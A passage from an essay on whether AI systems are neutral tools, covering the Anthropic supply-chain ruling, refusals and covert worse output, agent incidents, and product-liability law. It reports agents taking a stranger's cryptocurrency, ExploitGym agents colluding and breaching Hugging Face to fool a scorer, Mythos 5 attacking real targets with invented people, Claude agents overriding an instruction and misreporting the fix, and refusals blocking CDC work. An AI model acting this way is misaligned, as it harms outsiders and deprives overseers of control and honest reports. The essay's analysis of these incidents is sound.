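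Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude in this sense by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority didn't require a bad motive, and Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

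By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Michael's complaint about preferences built into the model therefore succeeded, although his complaint about interference had failed.

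The rulings are harder to reconcile on whether Anthropic could enforce its contracts through the model itself. Lin found the usage policy "purely contractual" and wrote that Anthropic had no technological means of enforcing it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defence system might therefore "fail to engage". Both could be right if Anthropic couldn't enforce a contractual limit on a model it had already delivered but could train the next one to refuse the prohibited use.

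Evidence that Anthropic would do so is thinner. PJ Media lists refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. These refusals look like general caution about violence and secrets, not enforcement of the two contractual bans. In a 2025 incident that Lin discusses, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, the refusals show that a model trained for the general public can obstruct legitimate specialist work, which is a worry for any government that depends on one.

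Henderson objected that the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. In her view, the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit it to subversive or deceptive acts, so it shouldn't cover a company that openly builds in safety restrictions. Frazier makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. National Law Review adds that the ruling could reach any supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying or send out a software update. Nearly all software suppliers can do at least one of these.

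Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

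### The buyer's neutral tool and the maker's reserved say

The department demanded a neutral tool while insisting that Claude wasn't one. These positions are consistent, but the problem is the assumption that another supplier had a neutral tool. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. That is a claim about the terms vendors will accept. A vendor that accepts "all lawful uses" still supplies a model whose training affects how it summarises an intercepted call, or which of forty names it picks out as suspicious.

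A perfectly neutral tool would not have satisfied the department either. A rifle is neutral in that it works equally well for a soldier and for the thief who steals it, and it fires whether or not the order was lawful. The department wanted a model that obeyed its own people and left them to judge what the law allowed. There is a good argument for this, since a government answers to courts and voters, while a software company mostly doesn't. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". But this is an argument about who should be in charge, and a model that always does what the department wants is loyal to the department rather than neutral.

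There is also a tension in Anthropic's position, because it sold Claude as a general-purpose model while limiting two uses. Amodei argued mainly that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. That resembles a ladder's load limit, which the manufacturer sets because it knows how the ladder fails, and can raise if it makes the ladder stronger. But Anthropic also told the court that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", an objection that better engineering wouldn't resolve.

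In court, Anthropic also stressed how little control it kept over a delivered model. In that respect it was much like a firm that sells garden spades, more so than the supplier of an ordinary hosted model is. But unlike a spade, Claude Gov was trained to decline some requests. Those dispositions came with the weights, so the model was not content-blind even though it was fairly separate from its maker.

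Limiting some uses of Claude also weakens Anthropic's excuse for the uses it permits. A power company can say it never considered that a burglar might use its electricity to run a drill, but Anthropic considered offensive cyber operations and agreed to them. This doesn't make the limits a mistake, but it means Anthropic can't defend the permitted uses by calling Claude a neutral instrument. Askell's comments suggest it wouldn't want to.

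### Worse service without a refusal

A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, but a model can also accept a request and do the job worse for some people than for others. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that it had given DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, some 30,000 programming prompts and checked the resulting code for security holes. When the prompts contained no politically sensitive details, 19 per cent of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet.

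DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests for code that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while the Western models that CrowdStrike tested almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the refusals. In earlier CrowdStrike tests, which The Washington Post reported in September, 22.8 per cent of DeepSeek's answers to requests for industrial control software were flawed. The figure rose to 42.1 per cent if the prompt said that Islamic State would run the software.

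Both sets of figures come from one company, so the second doesn't independently replicate the first. The results also don't show that DeepSeek wanted Tibetans to have bad software, though the customer in Tibet gets the same code whatever the reason. CrowdStrike thought it more likely that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content had given it negative associations that affected its code, and pointed to emergent misalignment as a possible parallel.

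Suppose an electricity grid supplied one district at 190 volts and the rest of the city at 230. A heater's power varies with the square of the voltage, so a kettle in that district would have only 68 per cent of its normal power and take nearly half as long again to boil. The residents would soon notice. But a program with a security hole may run normally for years until somebody attacks it. Even a customer who could spot every hole would need about 410 programs from requests with the sensitive detail and 410 from requests without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent in the share of programs with holes.

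In November 2026, Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, made a similar accusation against Claude, claiming that it had silently removed his members' stated skin-tone preferences. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) gives his version of events, in which an engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks that members had listed. One of Claude's helper agents set aside ethnicity as a "protected trait", and another then added skin tone. Claude assured the engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay, but hours later an agent deleted them and Claude reported a fix. The new rule discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who wanted light skin and blue eyes lost the blue eyes too.

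Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages work. Kozloski's evidence also calls for some caution, because he found the problem by asking a rival company's model whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and that question invites a yes. The same rule dropped preferences about features that Keeper's system didn't track, such as freckles, so the problem may partly have been clumsy programming. Even so, if his logs are accurate, Claude's agents replaced an explicit instruction with their own rule. Someone might approve of that rule and still object that Claude told the engineer the opposite.

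A maker can also choose to restrict a model without telling users. Huxiu's *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed interventions that limited Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI research without the user's knowledge, and withdrew them on 11 June. If the report is right, this differs from the DeepSeek case because Anthropic chose the effect. A warning would not have lifted the restriction, but it would have let the researcher take the work to another supplier.

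### Would removing refusals make a model neutral?

A model that answered every request would pass one test of content-blindness that current assistants fail. This gives some support to the view that a developer could restore a model's neutrality by removing its trained refusals. On this view, refusals are like the restricting software on Doctorow's locked computer.

However, a base model only continues text, so developers have to train it to comply with requests as well as to refuse them. An assistant that never refuses therefore still has a disposition that its developer chose. It would also keep its other defaults, and might still write worse code for Tibet, for example, since the code that CrowdStrike counted as flawed came from requests the model had accepted.

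The D.C. Circuit's use of "manipulate" has the same problem. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as taking the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". In that sense, Anthropic would manipulate Claude as much by training it to accept every military request as by training it to refuse some. The law can still treat the two differently, because Section 4713 concerns manipulation that denies or disrupts a function the government wants. But that distinction depends on what suits the customer, so it doesn't establish which version of Claude is neutral.

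Strangers are often less to blame for what they fail to do than for what they do. A defender might apply this to refusals, since adding one is an act and leaving one out is an omission, but the argument is less convincing for a developer deciding how to train its own product. In the invented example above, refusals stop 90 out of 100 malicious requests but also turn away 9,999 honest people. Without refusals, all the malicious and honest users get answers. A developer who knows these figures has to choose one result or the other. It may be right to choose the model without refusals, especially if the harm is small or the information is widely available in libraries, but it would need to defend the choice on those grounds.

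The developer could instead let each customer set the limits, much as a householder chooses which appliances to plug in. This would move some of the choice and responsibility to the customer. Anthropic partly did this when it gave the department looser terms than the public. But the developer would still decide which customers get the controls, which settings they can change and what the defaults are. Someone also has to choose on behalf of people who aren't customers, such as an American whose messages a surveillance system collects.

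## Autonomous action and the idea of an inert tool

A model that just answers questions can affect outsiders only if somebody acts on its answers, but an agent can affect them directly. In June 2026 an OpenAI model under test needed to buy something to complete its task. The testers hadn't given it any money, so it found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and paid from it. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), the model raised the question of permission in its written reasoning, then dismissed it on the grounds that the wallet's details were public and the money was probably abandoned.

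An inert tool does only what its user commands, but a command to an agent usually states a goal and leaves the agent to choose the means. If a traveller types "Get me a refund for Tuesday's cancelled train," the agent might fill in the operator's form, write to the operator every hour until it agrees to pay, or falsely claim that the traveller missed a funeral. All three serve her goal, but she didn't ask the agent to lie, and the lie also deceives a clerk who gave the agent no instructions at all.

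A user could approve each of an agent's steps, but approving 300 steps at 20 seconds each would take 100 minutes, and people use agents to avoid that work. A thermostat also acts without a new command each time, but it can only switch the boiler on or off, and the householder knows that when she buys it. An agent's user often can't list in advance the ways it might carry out a task.

### Pitt's argument and machines that decide

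On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher (2017) called agency the "one obvious way" in which technology could cease to be value-neutral. He thought neutrality had seemed plausible because humans had always conceived, made and used technology, so there was always a human to praise or blame. Technology that developed its own preferences and acted on them would break this pattern. He judged that AI had almost reached that point.

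Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, turn a similar thought against Pitt's defence of neutrality. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A value is an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action, so only something that decides can have one.
2. An artificial agent has a goal, ranks the options open to it and chooses between them.
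3. Developers can build a moral value into that ranking, so that the agent reliably chooses options that respect the value.
4. Therefore an artificial agent can embody a moral value.

The first premise comes from Pitt. He used it to exempt bridges because they don't make decisions, but that reason doesn't exempt a machine that ranks options and picks one. The conclusion is only that some technology can carry a moral value, not that every agent does.

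For the third premise, Swoboda and Lauwaert require an internal model of morality that ranks the options, so good behaviour alone isn't enough. A cash machine shows customers their true balance, but, as Moor pointed out in 2006, it has no representation of honesty and only follows instructions.

The evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based adventure games that Alexander Pan and colleagues assembled in 2023 and labelled for 13 kinds of wrongdoing, such as killing, stealing and betrayal. In one scene, an old enemy aims a rifle at the player, who can shoot him, grab the rifle or kick his legs from under him. The game rewards the player for killing the enemy.

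One agent learned by trial and error which options earned the most points. A second version also had an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgments that scored each option for immorality. In simplified form, this version picks the option *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) − λ*m*(*a*)

where *Q* is the expected reward, *m* the immorality score and λ the weight that the designers give to morality. Suppose shooting is worth 10 points and kicking 7, with immorality scores of 3 and 1. If λ is 2, shooting comes to 4 and kicking to 5, so the agent kicks.

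The agent with the conscience behaved better than the original in 10 of the 13 categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Pan and colleagues also tested agents built on GPT-4. One prompted to be a good person did better than an unprompted one in 12 categories and marginally worse in deception. The best-behaved GPT-4 agent was also told not to care about the game's achievements. These results show that designers can shift an agent's choices in a moral direction, though the counts don't measure how large the improvements were.

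### Representing a value and having one

If the designers changed the minus sign in the formula to a plus, the same artificial conscience would steer the agent towards the worst options, while representing immorality as accurately as before. Similarly, a fraudster needs an accurate idea of what honest people expect. A system can therefore represent a value without having it.

Swoboda and Lauwaert can reply that they also require the representation to guide the agent's choices reliably. This is a good reply, but it makes having a value a matter of degree. If λ were 0.1, the agent in the example would shoot, even though it would still represent shooting as worse.

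The GPT-4 results support their argument less strongly because the moral instructions were in the prompt, so a defender of neutrality can say that whoever wrote the prompt supplied the value and the agent merely followed it. That reply doesn't work for the artificial conscience, because the designers built it into the agent.

Pitt could also deny that picking the highest number amounts to endorsing anything. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes systems that align with our values from systems that share them, and says that only genuinely moral beings can share them. Swoboda and Lauwaert don't claim that agents are such beings, and they say it is highly uncertain whether AI could ever have consciousness, intentions or beliefs.

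If endorsement requires those things, Pitt can still hold that artifacts have no values. But this wouldn't show that every result of a technology can be traced to a human decision, because no human chose the stranger's wallet, whether or not the model's selection of it counts as a decision in Pitt's sense.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)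 reports that the agents were clearly told to use only the intended weakness and that other approaches would fail.

The test's creators estimated that perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these discovered it could leave messages for other agents in an internal service they all used. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

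The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they inferred from a published paper about ExploitGym that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they began looking for ways to fool it. Some hoped to find clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

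According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

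To find out why the agents joined in, METR studied their chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it acts. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Another AI model sorted the chains of thought, and METR didn't have time to check its work in detail. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but agrees that worries about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the flag. Those worries were mistaken, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, and so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

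OpenAI identified four tendencies behind the incident: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. An agent that adopts another agent's goal is doing more than choosing how to reach a goal set by a human. METR describes agents that gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent had hesitated to attack systems outside the test, but went ahead when another posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

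Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found no agent that tried to alert a human and at most six that considered it.

### AISI's 122 runs

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in one of its own evaluations. Agents built on seven models had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

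| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm.

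The overall rate was 8 per cent, and for Mythos 5 it was 21 per cent. But AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading the figures as failure rates for products on sale. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used. These results can't be used to estimate how often agents will deceive others in everyday tasks such as booking holidays.

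AISI then studied the worst case more closely. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of what the model had done so far, and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the model attacked just as often when the summary said the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model would agree that the attack was harmful and then carry it out.

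This is a real example of the gap between representing a value and having it. Mythos 5 could evidently represent the harm, but the representation didn't guide its choice. By Swoboda and Lauwaert's standard, it lacked the value of avoiding harm in this setting, or had it too weakly to affect what it did. The tendency persisted despite repeated corrections, which makes it stronger evidence than a single lapse, since people also do things they admit are wrong.

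### Fires, trains and faulty software

Machines did things their owners had not commanded long before AI. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unwanted orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Fires spread beyond the hearth, and a train whose brakes fail may run through the station, but nobody concludes that the train has goals. A defender of neutrality can say that OpenAI's agents malfunctioned in the same way, and that nobody expected a tool to be perfectly inert.

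The comparison is right that a machine can do great damage without a mind or an order from anyone, but it doesn't explain how the agents got round obstacles. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings, which stay pressed against a card that separates them from a magnet, with Romeo, who finds a way over the wall to reach Juliet. A runaway train is like the filings, because its path depends on the track and the gradient, not on its intended destination. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that agents were misusing, which wiped out an earlier message board. Within days, agents had found a way to set up another.

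Chess programs also work around obstacles, and most people call them tools. But a chess program chooses only from the legal moves, so the person who starts it knows that it won't do anything outside the game. An agent with internet access isn't limited to a fixed list of moves, so its user may know exactly what its goal is and still have little idea whom it will affect.

### The people who set up the tests

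The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) notes that critics of the industry blame many of these incidents on the companies' poor security. There is plenty of evidence for this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI admits it hadn't applied its usual safeguards to the evaluation. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

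AISI made mistakes too. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task seem impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people. In *Incident Report*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) says AISI itself "accidentally attacked other companies".

Human error explains how the agents could reach outsiders, and the people who made the errors could have prevented the harm. But human error doesn't explain why the agents took the opportunity, since an inert tool would not have acted on it. AISI also found that some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

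In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded from AISI's prompt that the models hadn't broken any rules but had found loopholes by taking their instructions too literally. That may be fair for AISI's case, but not for OpenAI's, where the instructions ruled out other approaches. Even in AISI's case, a prompt that doesn't forbid an action hasn't told the model to take it.

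The philosopher David Morrow's version of the neutrality thesis, which Danaher discusses in an essay that also appears on the IEET site, can accommodate these incidents. On this version, a new technology can have bad consequences only if people have vicious preferences or decent users act out of ignorance. OpenAI's researchers had the decent aim of measuring a danger, and they didn't know what their agents were doing. The agents therefore count as neutral, but only because of the researchers' ignorance.

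Danaher worries that Morrow's clause about ignorance makes neutrality too easy to establish, and the Hugging Face incident supports him. Under that clause, the less people know about what their agents are doing, the easier it is to call the agents neutral. Danaher would count only blameworthy ignorance. OpenAI's ignorance may well have been blameworthy, since one of its teams had noticed some of the behaviour in late May. But that is a judgment about the company's care, and it doesn't make the agents inert.

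### The model and the software around it

A more technical defence is that agency belongs to the harness, the software that carries out the model's commands, and that the model is inert.

The same weights can be much more or less dangerous depending on the harness and system prompt they run with. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems while attempting ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt.

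Changing the model also makes a large difference. Anthropic replayed the attack on the software project from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent under similar conditions. How an agent acts therefore depends on the model as well as the harness, so its developer can't attribute the result entirely to the harness.

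The reply has some force when one company releases weights and somebody else builds an agent with them, because the builder makes choices that the developer didn't make and may not know about. The reply has much less force when the same company supplies both the model and the harness, as OpenAI did in its own evaluation.

### Whether the agent is to blame

An agent can act on its own without being to blame for what it does. A guard dog that jumps a fence and bites the postman isn't inert, but people blame the owner who knew the fence was too low. In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow hanged for killing a child. This seems absurd now because blame normally requires the ability to understand what one is doing and respond to reasons against it, which a sow lacks.

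It is unclear whether current agents meet this condition. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote down ethical objections and then overrode them, which looks like understanding, but a model trained on human writing may produce such objections without understanding them. AISI couldn't establish when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and in the follow-up study Mythos 5 often justified its attack by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's report on the break-in, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

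One reader of Schneier's blog complained that talk of "runaway AI" helps large companies avoid accountability. Such talk would do so only if an agent's independence excused the people who built and ran it, but owners are still responsible for dogs that act on their own. OpenAI both made and used the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it had no customer to blame. Responsibility is more divided in AISI's case, because Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and AISI gave it internet access with the filters off, though neither ordered an attack on the software project.

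In October three US agencies published voluntary guidance on such events, which they call "control incidents". According to Eurasia Review, the term covers significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. A person who writes a threat with a pen is the first to be held responsible for it, but in a control incident nobody gave the harmful command, so any human responsibility depends on what the developer and the operator knew and could have prevented.

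## What suppliers of general-purpose things answer for in law

Power companies, makers of video recorders and internet providers have supplied general-purpose things that were involved in harm, and courts and legislatures have had to decide who should pay. If users alone were responsible for harm involving general-purpose things, these suppliers would have had almost nothing to answer for.

### Electricity and software as products

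The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out when companies must compensate people injured by their defective products. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A product is any movable thing, and "it includes electricity, digital manufacturing files, raw materials and software". The 1985 law that this directive replaces already covered electricity, so software is the important addition. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

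Liability is strict, so the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A power company is therefore liable if a surge of 1,000 volts sets fire to a kitchen. It isn't liable for a burglary committed with an electric drill, because the 230-volt current that powered the drill was as safe as anyone can expect.

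Courts deciding whether a model is defective have to weigh all the circumstances, since a model has no property like voltage that they can measure. These circumstances include reasonably foreseeable use, which is wider than the use the maker intended, and the needs of the people the product is for. The directive also helps claimants when a product is very complex. If a defect or causal link is excessively difficult to prove, but the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

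A company is not liable if it proves, for example, that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The maker of a component is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product. The law therefore gives most of the protection Ng wanted for the motor manufacturer, since a motor isn't defective just because someone puts it in a guided bomb. The manufacturer is still liable for a motor that electrocutes someone.

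A manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that a defect arose after the product was put on the market if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. The developer of a hosted model therefore can't escape liability by proving that the model was safe at launch and became dangerous after an update. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer.

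The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. The flat-hunter whom a model ranks thirty-eighth has no claim under it, and neither does Anna if she misses out on a job because of a lukewarm reference. The directive therefore doesn't cover much of the harm that a slanted default could do.

American courts disagree about whether electricity is a product. In *Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1985), a transformer had failed and sent thousands of volts into a house, injuring a woman. A California appeal court held that electricity becomes a product once the company delivers it to a customer, so strict liability applied. In *Otte v. Dayton Power & Light* (1988), farmers blamed stray voltage for harming their dairy cows. Ohio's supreme court decided that electricity was a service, so strict liability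 did not apply, though a company that supplies a service can still be liable for negligence. Neither decision depended on how many uses electricity has.

### Devices that can copy anything

Copyright law gives the argument from generality its best legal support. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, begins the history with a silent film of *Ben-Hur*. The Kalem Company made the film without a licence for the story and argued that it merely sold reels, which buyers could watch innocently in private. In 1911 the Supreme Court agreed that even the most innocent objects may be used unlawfully, but it held Kalem liable because the company had advertised the reels to theatres for the infringing use.

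Sony had done much less to encourage infringement when Universal and Disney sued it over the Betamax, an early home video recorder that people used to copy broadcast programmes. The Court ruled for Sony in 1984 by five votes to four. It borrowed a patent-law rule that protects sellers of ordinary goods, and held that selling copying equipment isn't contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Otherwise, film studios could have controlled sales of a machine that people also used in ways the studios had no right to forbid. Recording a programme to watch later was one such use, and the children's presenter Fred Rogers testified that he was glad for families to record his show.

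The Betamax rule concerns the range of uses a device allows, specifically whether buyers *can* use it lawfully on a substantial scale. This is reasonable for a video recorder, which has no default to examine because it doesn't suggest a film when the user hasn't decided what to record.

In *Grokster* (2005) the Court limited the rule. Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing software and couldn't control how people used it once they had it. The software had lawful uses, but the Court held that someone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results. It inferred that aim from three facts. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a service that record labels' lawsuits had shut down. They had also made no attempt to filter out infringing files, and their advertising income grew as people shared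 more. The lack of filters alone would not have been enough.

*Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, concerned a continuing service. Over two years, record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices of alleged copyright infringement. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in that time, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox, and seven justices joined an opinion that knowing about infringement isn't enough to make a provider liable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a provider must now have intended the infringement, either by inducing it or by offering a service tailored to it.

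Ochoa objects that this treats a service like a product. Sony sold a recorder and had nothing more to do with the buyer, whereas Cox kept serving customers after receiving notices about their accounts. Two justices agreed with the result but would have kept a wider rule against aiding and abetting. They thought Cox didn't know enough to have intended any specific infringement, since a notice identified a household's connection, not the person using it. This reasoning would help the supplier of a hosted model less, because it receives the request itself and usually knows which account sent it.

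AI companies have used the Betamax rule in copyright cases. When The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft argued in 2024 that copyright law was no more an obstacle to language models than it had been to the video recorder. The companies said they weren't liable if users got a model with many lawful uses to reproduce articles. In April 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the newspapers' claims of contributory infringement. *Cox* has since made such claims harder to win, and in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* the law firm Knobbe Martens expects the decision to matter for generative AI.

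The Betamax line of cases shows that American law sometimes protects a supplier because its product has many lawful uses. That protection applies only to claims that the supplier shares the blame for a customer's infringement. It did not cover Sony against claims over a recorder that caught fire or over copying Sony did itself.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates uses of AI, and its strictest requirements apply to uses such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. But since August 2025 it has also imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, whatever anyone builds with the models. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source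 models are exempt from the first two duties.

The Act adds further duties for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations does so. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them produce harmful output, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence. They don't require providers to guarantee that no user will do harm, which is what Ng feared SB 1047 would do.

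Duties can move when someone else changes the model. A company that turns a general assistant into a tool for sorting job applicants takes on the duties of a provider for that tool. For changes to the model itself, guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 suggest a test based on computing power. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Let *C*₀ be the computing power used originally and *C*₁ the power used for the modification. The duties move, for the modification only, if

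*C*₁ > *C*₀ / 3

If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a clinic would need more than 10²⁵ to become a provider, far more than any ordinary fine-tuning uses.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. Emergent misalignment, for example, takes a minute fraction of the computing used in the original training. The product liability directive's test fits such cases better, because a modification can be substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A company that retrained downloaded weights on bad medical answers and then sold the result could count as a manufacturer under the directive without becoming a provider under the Commission's test.

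### Chatbots as defective products

In the United States the main disputes are about whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become absorbed in conversations with characters on its app, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company also argued that software isn't a tangible good and so can't be subject to strict product liability.

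In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), she considered the app a product where the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in its ideas and expressions. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

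The contrast between design and expression comes from older cases about books. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after an encyclopedia led them to eat a poisonous species. In 1991 an appeal court held that they couldn't sue the publisher for a defective product, because fear of liability would discourage people from writing about anything risky. The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, by comparing a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use one. It added that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

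A chatbot resembles both the compass and the book. It answers a question about mushrooms much as the encyclopedia does, except that nobody wrote the answer in advance. A trained tendency to agree with whatever a distressed user says is part of the expression, because it appears only in the words of the model's replies. But the developer can change it for every user at once, like any other part of the design.

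Design is easier to separate from content in social media cases, because users supply most of the content and the company supplies the features. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a June 2026 ruling in which a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed a young user regardless of what she saw there. Plaintiffs suing AI companies will probably make similar arguments about design, but a chatbot's maker cannot attribute the chatbot's words to other users.

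### The misuse defence in *Raine*

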